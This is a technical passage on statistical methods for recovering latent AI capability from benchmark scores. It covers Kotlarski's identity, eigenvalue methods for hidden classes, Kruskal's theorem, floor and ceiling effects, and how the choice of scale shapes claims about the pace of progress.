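Kotlarski (1967), in *On Characterizing the Gamma and the Normal Distribution*, proved that the joint distribution of two such measures determines the distributions of all three hidden quantities, up to a shift. Assuming that u₁ has mean zero fixes the shift, and the mean of u₂ doesn't matter. If u₁ had mean b, the integral would gain the term ibt and the recovered distribution would move by b. For example, if the benchmark with error u₁ scored every model 5 points too high, the whole recovered distribution would be 5 points too high, and we couldn't detect this from the scores.

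The classical version also requires that the characteristic functions are never zero. The two-group population violates this because cos t is zero at t = π/2, where the identity divides by zero. Kotlarski showed with an example that the condition can't simply be dropped. In his example, the trait varies continuously in one population and takes only evenly spaced values in another, yet the joint distribution of the scores is the same. The characteristic functions of the errors are zero outside a short interval, which removes the information that would distinguish the populations. These errors are very heavy-tailed, though, unlike those of a benchmark.

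For more ordinary errors, Evdokimov and White (2011) found much weaker conditions in *Some Extensions of a Lemma of Kotlarski*, published in *Econometric Theory* in 2012. They start from the difference X₁ − X₂, in which the trait cancels, and recover the distribution of u₁ first. They then divide the characteristic function of X₁ by that of u₁ to get φ(t), filling any gaps by continuity. The trait's characteristic function may have zeros anywhere, u₁'s may have zeros where its slope is not also zero, and u₂'s may have isolated zeros. In the two-group example, the characteristic functions of normal errors have no zeros, so this method recovers cos t for every t.

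Evdokimov and White also give a condition that is easier to interpret. If the tails of u₁ are no thicker than exponential, identification holds wherever the zeros are. If a benchmark's score and the trait are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is bounded, so benchmarks would meet this condition.

The independence requirement can also be relaxed. Hu (2022), in *Identification of Unobservables in Observations*, requires full independence only of u₂, the error of the score inside the exponential. The other error, u₁, only needs a mean of zero at every value of the trait, so its spread may vary with capability. The highlighted line of the proof then becomes E[u₁ exp(isθ)] × ψ(s), and the first factor is zero because u₁ averages zero among models with the same θ.

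### Estimation, and work from 2025 and 2026

The identity is exact for an infinite population, but estimates from a finite table can be unreliable. In the two-group example, the denominator at s = 4 has a magnitude of 0.012. With 96 models, such an average has a sampling error of about 0.1, and reducing that error to the size of the denominator would take about 7,000 models. Most leaderboards have too few models to recover detail in the distribution that depends on large values of s.

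One way to avoid dividing by a tiny number is to stop the proof a step earlier. Kato, Sasaki and Ura (2018), in *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity*, use the equivalent condition

E[(iX₁φ(t) − φ′(t)) exp(itX₂)] = 0

They look for all the distributions that satisfy it within sampling error and build a confidence band from them. This works even if the characteristic functions have zeros, and the band should be wide when the data are uninformative.

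Argañaraz and Escanciano (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Unobserved Heterogeneity*, note that estimates of a hidden distribution may converge only at a logarithmic rate. At a rate of 1/log n, halving the error means squaring the number of models, for example from 400 to 160,000. Argañaraz and Escanciano therefore construct tests for particular moments of the trait, such as the average of θ², without estimating the distributions of the errors. Their method also works when a loading is unknown. For most questions about benchmarks, a few moments with valid error bars would be more useful than a poor estimate of the trait's whole distribution.

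*A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (Luo, 2026) gives a different proof, which uses large gaps between the scores instead of characteristic functions. If errors lie between −5 and +5 points and a model's second score exceeds its first by 9.8, the second error must be between 4.8 and 5, so subtracting 5 from the second score gives the trait to within 0.2 points. Because the errors are independent of the trait, the trait has the same distribution among models with such gaps as in the whole population. Luo extends the argument to unbounded errors whose tails are thinner than those of a normal distribution.

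Luo's main application is to data where only some ranked measurements are available, such as the highest bids in an auction. A developer who ran a model five times and published the two best scores would create the same problem. Selecting the best scores makes their errors dependent even if the runs were independent, so the usual proof fails. Luo shows that the distribution can still be recovered if we know the number of runs and the ranks of the published scores, and if all the errors come from one distribution.

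Franguridi and Moon (2026), in *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models*, apply the identity repeatedly to data with two hidden contributions. A score on a command-line benchmark, for example, might be the sum of a contribution from the model, one from its scaffold, and an error. The distribution of the model's contribution can be recovered from two scores that share only the model, and the scaffold's from two that share only the scaffold. These contributions must all be independent, and they would not be if developers tuned scaffolds to particular models. The classical condition on zeros allows some discrete distributions with finitely many values, although Franguridi and Moon write that it excludes all of them. If 80% of models are at 0 and 20% at 1, the characteristic function has no zeros because its magnitude never falls below 0.6.

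### Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling

If error is fully independent of the trait, every model can have the same errors. If an error of +5 points is possible, a model with an expected score of 98% would sometimes score 103%, which is impossible. With errors of up to 5 points in either direction, the additive form can hold only if every expected score lies between 5% and 95%.

Errors therefore have to shrink as scores approach their limits. On 500 randomly drawn items, the typical sampling error falls from 2.2 points for a model with an expected score of 50% to 0.6 points for one at 98%. Persistent errors must shrink too. A gap of 10 points either way from training on chemistry, as in the earlier example, is possible for models that average 60% but not for models that average 98%.

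Schennach calls an error strongly classical if it is independent of the trait, and weakly classical if it only has mean zero at each value of the trait. An error that shrinks near the ceiling can be weakly classical but not strongly classical. Weakly classical errors are enough for the three-covariance formula if they are also independent of each other once θ is fixed, because the unwanted terms in the covariances still average to zero. Kotlarski's identity needs strongly classical errors, but Hu's version needs one only in the score inside the exponential. For that score, an analyst could use a benchmark on which every model in the population scores between 30% and 70%. With 500 items, its sampling error would stay between 2.0 and 2.2 points, which is close to constant.

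A second problem affects even the three-covariance formula. Scores can't pass 100%, so if capability can keep rising, the expected score must flatten out, at different levels of capability on easy and hard benchmarks. The table below shows expected scores for four equally common groups of invented models.

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 27% | 5% | 1% |
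| −1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 73% |

With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the medium benchmark has a covariance of 0.095 with each of the others, and the easy and hard benchmarks have a covariance of 0.061. The formula then gives the medium benchmark a trait variance of 0.148. The expected scores on that benchmark have a variance of only 0.129, so the formula implies a negative error variance whenever the actual error variance is below 0.019. For the easy benchmark, the formula's trait variance is too low, because it counts 27% of the variance that capability produces as error. The errors in this example are independent, so the curved relationship alone causes both mistakes.

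### What a logit transformation repairs

The logit of a score p is log(p / (1 − p)). It has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches the scale near both ends, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes about 3 and 99% about 4.6. In the table, each step up in capability adds exactly 2 to the logit of the expected score on every benchmark. The variances and covariances of these logits are all 5, so the formula gives 5 × 5 / 5 = 5, the right answer. Taking logits works exactly here because the invented curves are logistic, but real curves may have another shape.

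After the logit transformation, the error still depends on the trait, but it is now largest at the ends of the scale instead of the middle, because stretching the ends also stretches the errors there. With 500 items and an expected score of p, the typical sampling error in logits is about 1 / √(500p(1 − p)), which rises from 0.09 at an expected score of 50% to 0.32 at 98%. Taking the arcsine of the square root of the score instead makes the sampling error nearly constant, but it leaves the scale bounded and doesn't straighten logistic curves.

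Perfect scores are another difficulty, since the logit of 100% is infinite. A common fix is to add half an item to the counts of both right and wrong answers. A model with 500 out of 500 right then gets a logit of 6.9, and one with 499 gets 5.8. Near 50%, one extra right answer adds only 0.008. The estimated distance between the best models would therefore depend heavily on a single item and on the choice of correction.

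The logit also assumes that the limits are 0% and 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, and if 4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 96%. Rescaling scores so that the true floor becomes 0% and the true ceiling becomes 100% helps if both are known, but a weak model with unlucky guesses can then score below 0%, where the logit is undefined.

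The logit transforms each score separately, so it doesn't affect whether the scores are conditionally independent. Two benchmarks that share mislabelled items will have dependent errors on either scale.

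## Recovering the trait from three scores with errors of any form

The formulas for additive errors assume that the expected score rises linearly with the trait, which benchmark scores don't do near 0% and 100%. Another method allows measurement channels of any shape by treating each one as an unknown table of probabilities. It works out the tables from the joint distribution of three scores, which must still be independent given the trait. The smallest case has two classes of models and three pass/fail benchmarks.

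### Two classes and three pass/fail benchmarks

Suppose half the models in a population are strong and half are weak. Strong models pass benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and weak models with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Testers don't know any of these numbers. They see only how often each combination of results occurs:

| Benchmark 1 | All models: passed 2 | All models: failed 2 | Passed 3: passed 2 | Passed 3: failed 2 |
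|---|---|---|---|---|
| passed | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.264 | 0.156 |
| failed | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.091 | 0.139 |

The top left entry is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.31. Multiplying its two terms by 0.9 and 0.4 gives 0.264, the share of models that passed all three. We can write the two halves of the table as matrices, with each inner bracket holding a row:

M = [[0.31, 0.24], [0.14, 0.31]]

N = [[0.264, 0.156], [0.091, 0.139]]

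The first column of M describes the models that passed benchmark 2, and the first column of N describes those among them that also passed benchmark 3. The second columns do the same for models that failed benchmark 2. A single matrix turns both columns of M into the columns of N:

N·M⁻¹ = [[0.96, −0.24], [0.14, 0.34]]

where M⁻¹ is the inverse of M. For example, 0.96 × 0.31 − 0.24 × 0.14 = 0.264.

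In a group of only strong models, the column for passing and failing benchmark 1 is (0.8, 0.2), and 90% of the models pass benchmark 3. Because results are independent within a class, those 90% have the same split on benchmark 1 as the rest, so this matrix multiplies the column by 0.9, giving (0.72, 0.18). For a group of only weak models, it multiplies (0.3, 0.7) by 0.4. In a mixed group the proportions change, because selecting models that passed benchmark 3 removes a larger share of the weak ones.

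We can therefore find the two classes by looking for the columns that the matrix only rescales. These are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix solve a quadratic equation, here

x² − 1.3x + 0.36 = 0

where 1.3 = 0.96 + 0.34 and 0.36 = 0.96 × 0.34 + 0.24 × 0.14. The solutions are 0.9 and 0.4, the pass rates on benchmark 3. For the eigenvalue 0.9, a column (a, b) has to satisfy 0.96a − 0.24b = 0.9a, so a = 4b. Since passing and failing must add up to 1, the column is (0.8, 0.2). The eigenvalue 0.4 gives (0.3, 0.7) in the same way.

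The size of each class follows from the overall pass rate on benchmark 1, which is 0.31 + 0.24 = 0.55. If a share π of the models is strong, then 0.8π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.55, so π = 0.5. Repeating the calculation with benchmarks 1 and 2 swapped gives the pass rates on benchmark 2.

### Where each assumption enters

Let A = [[0.8, 0.3], [0.2, 0.7]] hold the probabilities of passing and failing benchmark 1, with one column per class, and let B = [[0.7, 0.2], [0.3, 0.8]] do the same for benchmark 2. Let D be the diagonal matrix of class shares, 0.5 and 0.5, and C the diagonal matrix of pass rates on benchmark 3, 0.9 and 0.4. Then

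M = A D Bᵀ and N = A C D Bᵀ

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. In the product N·M⁻¹, the factors D and Bᵀ cancel and leave A C A⁻¹, a matrix whose eigenvectors are the columns of A and whose eigenvalues are the entries of C.

Both products rely on conditional independence. If benchmarks 1 and 3 shared items, the strong models that passed benchmark 3 would do better on benchmark 1 than strong models in general. Selecting them would then change the proportions within A's columns as well as the columns' size.

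M must also be invertible, so its determinant, 0.31 × 0.31 − 0.24 × 0.14 = 0.0625, can't be zero. For two pass/fail benchmarks, this determinant equals the covariance between their results. In terms of the unknowns, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.7 − 0.2), which would be zero if one class were empty or if either benchmark had the same pass rate in both classes. Testers can check that the determinant isn't zero by seeing whether the two benchmarks correlate.

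Benchmark 3 must have different pass rates in the two classes. If both classes passed it with probability 0.9, selecting the models that passed would multiply every column by 0.9. Every column would then be an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors would not identify the two classes. Testers would have only M, which other explanations fit equally well. For instance, pass rates of 0.8625 and 0.2375 on benchmark 1 and 0.65 and 0.25 on benchmark 2 give the same M.

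The calculation doesn't determine the names of the classes. An analyst can call the class with the higher pass rates "strong", but swapping the names wouldn't change the data. Statisticians call this label swapping.

Allman, Rhodes and colleagues (2014) set out this procedure in *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* and remark that researchers have rediscovered its main idea several times. As with the three-covariance formula, the answer fits the data perfectly if its values are possible, but some data produce impossible values. For the 100 invented models that no single rising trait could explain, the eigenvalues are 1.17 and −0.17, which can't be pass rates because they fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

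Even when the assumptions hold, sampling error can produce impossible answers. Among 100 models from the strong-and-weak population, we would expect counts of about 26, 16, 9 and 14 in the four cells of N, which give eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.40. If the counts were instead 28, 15, 8 and 14, and M were unchanged, the larger eigenvalue would be 1.01.

### Matching classes across groups of models

Label swapping is harmless when it affects the whole population, but it can cause errors if an analyst recovers the classes separately in different groups. Suppose some models ran with tools and others without, and tools may affect all three benchmarks. The eigenvalue calculation works within each group but returns two unnamed classes each time, so there are four ways to name the classes across the two groups. Swapping the names in both groups together doesn't change the explanation, so the four namings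 give two different explanations of the data.

The explanations can differ on whether tools help. The 2014 paper by Allman and colleagues gives a numerical example with the same structure, in which an observed factor influences three other variables and a hidden class influences all four. Two explanations produce exactly the same observable distribution, but the factor lowers the probability of an outcome by 14 percentage points in one and raises it by 6 points in the other.

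Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2022) use the eigenvalue argument in *The Promises of Parallel Outcomes* for medical questions, such as how smoking affects vitamin C levels when a hidden factor influences both. To match the classes, they assume that on at least one outcome, the difference between the classes has the same sign at every level of exposure. For benchmarks, the equivalent assumption would be that strong models pass benchmark 1 more often than weak ones, both with and without tools. This seems mild if the classes really differ in capability, but it would fail if tools helped weak models so much that they overtook strong ones.

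### More classes, and Kruskal's theorem

The same argument works for more than two classes if scores fall into more than two bands. With three classes and bands for low, middle and high scores, M is a 3×3 matrix. Its inverse exists only if the three classes' score distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the other two, even with negative weights.

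In 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem with weaker assumptions. It uses a measure of how well a benchmark separates the classes, now called the Kruskal rank and written κ (kappa). The Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that *every* choice of k classes has linearly independent score distributions, whereas the ordinary rank requires this of *at least one* choice. The table gives the percentage of models in the low, middle and high bands for three invented benchmarks.

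| Benchmark | Weak models | Medium models | Strong models | Ordinary rank | Kruskal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates all classes | 70, 20, 10 | 20, 60, 20 | 10, 20, 70 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium looks like a mixture | 60, 30, 10 | 35, 30, 35 | 10, 30, 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Saturated | 60, 30, 10 | 0, 10, 90 | 0, 10, 90 | 2 | 1 |

On the second benchmark, a population of medium models would have the same score distribution as one that is half weak and half strong. Any two classes still have different distributions, so the benchmark's Kruskal rank is 2. On the saturated benchmark, medium and strong models have identical distributions, which alone reduces its Kruskal rank to 1.

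Allman and colleagues, in their 2009 paper, restate Kruskal's theorem for hidden classes. If there are r classes, none of them empty, and three scores that are independent within each class, then the joint distribution of the scores determines every class's share and score distributions, up to the names of the classes, provided that

κ₁ + κ₂ + κ₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For three classes, the sum must be at least 8. Two benchmarks that separate all classes and one of the "mixture" type give exactly 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Replacing the "mixture" benchmark with the saturated one lowers the sum to 7. The saturated benchmark can't help distinguish medium from strong models, and the other two aren't enough to distinguish them on their own.

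The eigenvalue argument covers the case where two benchmarks have Kruskal rank r and the third has at least 2. Kruskal's theorem covers more cases. For example, five classes need Kruskal ranks that sum to at least 12. Three benchmarks with four score bands each can reach 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, even though none has enough bands to separate five classes by itself. However, according to the 2014 paper, the known proofs of the full theorem didn't provide a way to calculate the answer, while the eigenvalue argument does.

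Kruskal's condition also rules out the artificial variable that assigned one of eight types to each pattern of results on three pass/fail benchmarks. With eight classes, the three Kruskal ranks would have to sum to at least 18, but a pass/fail benchmark has a rank of at most 2, so the sum is at most 6.

### Pass/fail tests in larger numbers

Pass/fail tests can separate more than two classes if there are more of them. In the 2009 paper, Allman and colleagues show that for almost all pass rates, the number of tests needed is at most

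2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. This gives three tests for two classes, five for three or four classes, and seven for eight. The proof combines tests into three larger measures. For four classes, we can treat the results on two pairs of tests as scores with four possible values each and leave the fifth test alone. The Kruskal ranks are then usually 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the required 10.

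Five tests are the fewest that can identify four classes, because four tests supply only 15 probabilities for 19 unknowns. Five is also the minimum for three classes, as Goodman's counterexample with four tests shows. If every item of a 500-item benchmark counted as a separate test, the formula would allow far more classes than anyone needs, but all the items would have to be independent within each class.

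"Almost all" means that the exceptions, such as two classes with exactly equal pass rates, have zero volume in the space of possible pass rates. Allman and colleagues argue that a result with such exceptions is generally sufficient for data analysis. It is less reassuring for benchmarks, because developers keep improving their models until a benchmark saturates, which pushes pass rates towards an exception. If benchmark 2 in the two-class example had pass rates of 0.97 and 0.96, the determinant of M would be 0.00125, while its sampling error with 96 models would be about 0.009. Reducing the sampling error to the size of the determinant would take over 5,000 models, so the estimates would be worthless on any existing leaderboard even though the theorem would still hold.

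Scores that can take many values are more informative. Allman and colleagues prove that three continuous scores are enough for any number of classes, provided that the number is known and the classes' distributions are linearly independent on every score. They cut each score into enough bands to apply Kruskal's theorem. The other results on classes also require a known number of classes, and capability doesn't obviously come in classes.

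### A continuous trait

Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, extended the eigenvalue argument to a trait that varies continuously. For a fixed value x₃ of the third score, we can reorder the earlier equation for the joint distribution:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) p(x₃ | θ) p(θ) p(x₂ | θ) dθ

This has the same structure as N = A C D Bᵀ, with an integral over all values of θ in place of a sum over two classes. It defines an integral operator, which works like a matrix with a row for every score on benchmark 1 and a column for every score on benchmark 2. Summing over all values of x₃ gives the counterpart of M. Combining the two operators as in N·M⁻¹ gives an operator whose eigenvalues are p(x₃ | θ), one for each value of θ. The matching eigenvector is the distribution of benchmark 1 scores at that value of θ.

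Deaner (2023), in *Controlling for Latent Confounding with Triple Proxies*, restates the theorem's conditions. Apart from a technical one about bounded densities, there are four:

- The three scores are independent given the trait.
- Two of the scores have injective channels, so that different distributions of the trait always give different distributions of the score. This takes the place of the invertible matrices A and B.
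- Any two values of the trait give different distributions of the remaining score. This ensures that the eigenvalues can tell trait values apart.
- Some known feature of one score's distribution, such as its mean or median, equals the trait.

The joint distribution of the three scores then determines all three channels and the distribution of the trait. Errors can depend on the trait, so they can shrink near the ceiling. The expected score can follow any curve that meets the conditions. The theorem therefore avoids both problems that bounded scores cause for additive errors.

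### Injectivity and saturated benchmarks

Saturation violates injectivity. Suppose that above some level of capability, every model has the same distribution of scores on a benchmark, clustered around 97%. Then a population of models just above that level would have the same distribution of scores as a population far above it. Such a benchmark can't serve as the remaining score either, because that score must distinguish any two values of the trait. A very hard benchmark has the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where all weak models score near zero or near the level of random guessing.

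A leaderboard that covers several years can easily include models at both extremes. One solution is to study a narrower population, such as the models released in one year. Another is to treat an easy and a hard benchmark as one two-part measure. The theorem allows this because each of the three measures can consist of several scores, whose errors may depend on each other.

A benchmark also needs enough items, because an injective measure must have at least as many possible values as the trait (Hu 2016, *Econometrics of Unobservables*). For example, a benchmark might have two items, each of which a model answers correctly with probability θ, independently of the other. If half the models have θ = 0.3 and half have θ = 0.7, then 29% of models get no items right, 42% get one and 29% get two. These percentages are the same if 75% of the models have θ = 0.5, 12.5% have θ = 0.1 and 12.5% have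 θ = 0.9, so the scores can't distinguish the two populations.

The two populations look the same because scores on two such items depend only on the averages of θ and θ². Scores on 500 such items depend on the averages of all powers up to θ⁵⁰⁰. A 500-item benchmark is therefore not strictly injective for a continuous trait, but it misses only details of the distribution that are too fine to matter in practice. Schennach cites a result by Williams that even pass/fail measures can identify the distribution of a continuous trait in the limit of many separate measures.

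The requirement on the remaining score is much weaker than injectivity. Deaner notes that even a pass/fail measure can meet it, if the probability of passing differs at every value of the trait. A single hard task would work if every increase in capability made success even slightly more likely, but not if models below some threshold always failed and those above it always passed. The measure doesn't have to be a benchmark. In Deaner's main example, on students' academic aptitude, two measures are test scores and the third can be later grades. For AI models, the third could be how often they succeed in paid work, if this is independent of the two benchmark scores given capability.

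### What the normalisation fixes

Without the last condition, the theorem determines the trait only up to a one-to-one relabelling of its values. For instance, we could replace θ with θ³ and adjust every channel to match without changing the distribution of the scores.

The simplest normalisation for benchmarks is to define the trait as the expected score on one reference benchmark, which works if that expected score always rises with capability. A trait value of 0.7 then means that a model would score 70% on average on the reference benchmark. The choice of benchmark affects how far apart models appear. In the earlier table of curved scores, the two strongest groups are 4 points apart with the easy benchmark as reference and 46 points apart with the hard one, though both choices rank the groups in the same order.

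Only one of the three measures has to satisfy this condition, and the feature that equals the trait doesn't have to be the mean. Schennach notes that censoring doesn't affect the median and truncation doesn't affect the mode, as long as the cut-off doesn't reach the centre of the distribution. Suppose a leaderboard reports every score above 95% as "95%". This changes the mean score at a given level of capability but not the median, if the median is below 95%. If developers withhold scores below some level, the mode can still equal the trait even though the mean doesn't.

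Some questions don't need a normalisation. Deaner uses the trait only to adjust for differences between students when estimating the effect of an educational programme, and an average effect stays the same however the trait is labelled. The share of a benchmark's variance that capability explains doesn't depend on the labels either. But an arbitrary relabelling can scramble the order of the trait's values, so ranking models requires at least the assumption that some feature of the scores rises with the trait. Deaner cites work by Freyberger in which such an assumption is enough to identify quantities that depend on quantiles of the trait. Testers could then compare the median model with one at the 90th percentile without choosing a unit for capability.

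### Several traits at once

Hu and Schennach's theorem also covers several traits, such as reasoning and factual recall, but injectivity is then much harder to satisfy. A single percentage can't continuously encode two quantities without losing information, so each measure needs at least as many scores as there are traits.

*Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (Hu, 2025) shows that linear statistical models can be identified without injectivity. The setting has L traits and three measures, each made up of several scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the traits plus an error, where the weights are the score's loadings. For benchmarks, a measure could be a suite of tests.

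Suppose three suites contain two scores each, with these loadings:

| Suite | Score | Loading on reasoning | Loading on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | c | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | e | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | f | 1 | 1 |

The two traits are independent, with a mean of zero and an average cube of 1, and scores are measured from their population averages. Hu's method uses the average product of three scores, one from each suite. For a, c and e, this is 2 × 1 × 3 for reasoning plus 1 × 1 × 1 for recall, or 7. Arranging the averages with a and b as rows and c and d as columns gives one matrix for e and another for f:

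T_e = [[7, 8], [6, 9]] and T_f = [[3, 4], [4, 7]]

The product T_e·T_f⁻¹ is [[3.4, −0.8], [1.2, 0.6]]. Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the ratios of e's loadings to f's on reasoning and on recall. The eigenvector for 3 is proportional to (2, 1), the loadings of a and b on reasoning, and the eigenvector for 1 is proportional to (1, 3), their loadings on recall. We have separated the two traits even though every score depends on both.

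Scores a and b never appear in the same product, so their errors may correlate in any way, but errors in different suites must not predict each other. If a skewed nuisance factor, such as the quality of the evaluation code, affected all three suites, it would enter the averages just as another trait would. An analyst with only two suites can't simply split one to make a third, because errors within a suite may be dependent.

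In general, the averages of triple products determine the loadings, up to the order and scale of the traits, if

κ₁ + κ₂ + κ₃ ≥ 2L + 2

κ is again a Kruskal rank, but for traits instead of classes. It is the largest k such that every set of k traits has linearly independent loadings within a suite. If each suite's loadings have the highest ordinary and Kruskal rank that the suite's size allows, three suites of two scores can separate two traits, and three suites of four scores can separate five. This holds even if all three suites have the same loadings.

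### What Hu's method assumes about the traits

The traits must have skewed distributions, because the average cube of a trait is zero if its distribution is symmetric. A few extreme models can distort the averages of triple products as much as they distort the averages of cubes that can identify loadings from two scores.

Hu also assumes that the value of one trait doesn't affect the average squares and products of the others. This is unlikely to hold for capabilities that develop together. Suppose reasoning and recall each have variance 1, and recall equals 0.8 times reasoning plus an independent remainder. The average square of recall is then 0.36 among models with average reasoning, but 2.92 among models whose reasoning is two standard deviations above average. Since benchmark scores correlate so strongly, an analyst would probably have to define the traits instead as a general capability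 plus specialised skills unrelated to it.

To recover the distributions of the traits as well as the loadings, Hu assumes full independence among the traits and between the errors of different suites, and combines scores so that Kotlarski's identity applies. In the example, once the units of the traits are fixed, 0.6a − 0.2b equals reasoning plus an error, because recall cancels (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0). In the second suite, 2c − d also equals reasoning plus an error. The two combinations share only reasoning, so Kotlarski's identity gives its distribution.

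When there are more traits than a suite can separate, some of the unwanted traits don't cancel. Hu works through a case with eight traits and three suites of seven scores, each with a Kruskal rank of 6. One combination of scores from the first suite contains trait 1 and remnants of traits 7 and 8, and one from the second contains trait 1 and a remnant of trait 2. The condition on the Kruskal ranks guarantees that such combinations share only the wanted trait, so the remnants can count as independent errors.

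Another result doesn't require the traits to be fully independent, but it keeps the assumption about squares and products, so it wouldn't cover the example of reasoning and recall. It also requires one suite to have at least as many scores as there are traits, with linearly independent loadings. The other two suites must meet the same condition when combined, and their Kruskal ranks must add up to at least L + 2.

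### Several traits and curved scores

Like the three-covariance formula, Hu's results on loadings assume that scores are linear in the trait, an assumption that fails near a benchmark's floor and ceiling. Allowing nonlinear scores leads to the unsolved problem of extending Kruskal's theorem to continuous traits. Hu knew of no such extension as of December 2025. Hu and Schennach's theorem is a partial substitute, but it requires injectivity.

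Hu proposes a "signal rank" to replace the Kruskal rank when scores are nonlinear. Roughly, it is the number of traits an analyst can separate, whichever traits are chosen, by recoding a suite's scores without losing information. Hu proves that three suites identify everything if their signal ranks add up to at least 2L + 2, but the proof needs strong extra assumptions. The traits must be independent, and one suite must be able to separate all of them. Hu also assumes, rather than proves, that a distribution calculated partway through the proof determines one of the measurement channels. Hu calls this a high-level assumption and suggests that the requirement for one suite to separate all the traits may be unnecessary.

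Zheng and colleagues keep the injectivity conditions and ask what else would separate the traits when scores are nonlinear. One of their answers is that, for every trait, there must be a set of scores that have only that trait in common. For example, a chemistry exam and a legal exam that both need reasoning could isolate reasoning. But the condition fails when a general capability affects every score, which is the situation that makes people want a single capability index. Any set of scores that have chemistry knowledge in common would then also have general capability in common, so no set could isolate chemistry knowledge.

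Their other answer uses changes in the distribution of the traits across known settings, such as release periods. With n traits, it requires at least 2n + 1 settings whose distributions differ in sufficiently varied ways, so two traits would need at least five periods. A general capability could then affect every score, but it would have to be independent of the other traits within each period.

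## From a population of models to the value for one model

Even when all its conditions hold, a recovery theorem recovers only the distribution of capability in a population of models, whereas most people reading a leaderboard want to know the capability of one model. Without a normalisation, the scores can determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

### Ranks without distances

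Replacing θ with θ³ earlier left the distribution of the scores unchanged, and replacing it with any other increasing function of θ would too. Suppose the expected score on a benchmark of difficulty d follows the logistic curve 1 / (1 + exp(d − θ)). If we define η = exp(θ), this score equals η / (η + exp(d)). The table shows three invented models, released a year apart, and two benchmarks with difficulties of 0 and 2.

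| Release year | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B | θ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 12% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 73% | 27% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2026 | 88% | 50% | 2 | 7.4 |

Progress is steady at one unit a year on the θ scale. On the η scale it speeds up, from a gain of 1.7 in the first year to 4.7 in the second. If we define capability as the expected score on benchmark A, progress slows down, from a gain of 23 points to 15. The models fall in the same order on all three scales, and more data from these benchmarks couldn't show which scale is right.

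The psychometrician William Stout proved that the trait is unique up to an increasing transformation for long tests with one dominant trait. Junker relies on this result. Ellis and Junker found a similar ordinal uniqueness for scores that can take any numerical value, which would include percentages.

Claims about the speed of progress depend on the distances between models' scores as well as their ranks. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index sped up by 90% in April 2024. If we stretched the scale by a factor of 1.9 below the best score at that time, the acceleration would disappear and every model would keep its rank. The argument against stretching it is that the index is based on a logistic curve for every benchmark, and the curve of any benchmark that covers scores on both sides of that point would no longer be logistic. The evidence for an acceleration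 therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

Another common scale is the time horizon, developed by the research group METR. It is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by the time people need for the task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch index and found that a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to exp(3.69C), where C is its estimated capability (R² = 0.85). They put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The steps from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 are nearly equal in C, but under the fitted relation the second adds about eight times as much to the time horizon as the first.

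### How precisely several scores locate one model

Suppose we have fixed the scale and each of K scores for a model equals θ + eₖ, where the error eₖ has mean zero and variance s² among models with the same θ. This variance includes persistent errors as well as random ones. The mean of the K scores is θ plus the mean of the errors, and its error variance is

Var((e₁ + … + e_K) / K) = (s² + … + s²) / K² = s² / K

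The variance of a sum normally includes the covariances between its terms. Conditional independence makes these zero, so only the K variances remain.

The table below shows how precision improves if s² = 0.5 and the trait has a variance of 1 in the population, as in the earlier example of a single score. The last column assumes normal errors and two models whose capabilities differ by half a unit.

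| Independent scores | Error variance of the mean | Typical error | Chance that the better model has the higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 84% |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.18 | 98% |

Halving the typical error takes four times as many scores. Testing more models doesn't help here, except by improving our knowledge of the benchmarks.

When benchmarks differ in quality, as they usually do, a plain average can be a poor choice. The three benchmarks in the earlier example had loadings of 10, 12 and 8 and error variances of 50, 36 and 100. Dividing each score by its loading gives three direct measures of the trait, with error variances of 50/10² = 0.5, 36/12² = 0.25 and 100/8² = 1.56. Their plain average has an error variance of (0.5 + 0.25 + 1.56) / 9 = 0.26, which is slightly worse than using benchmark 2 alone. Weighting each measure by the inverse of its error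 variance reduces the error variance of the average to 1 / (2 + 4 + 0.64) = 0.15.

A benchmark's usefulness also depends on the model being measured. As we saw with logits, item sampling causes larger errors on the trait's scale when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. The error variance is about 13 times as large at an expected score of 98% as at 50%. A leaderboard with dozens of benchmarks may still give poor estimates of its best models' capability, because most of the benchmarks are saturated for them.

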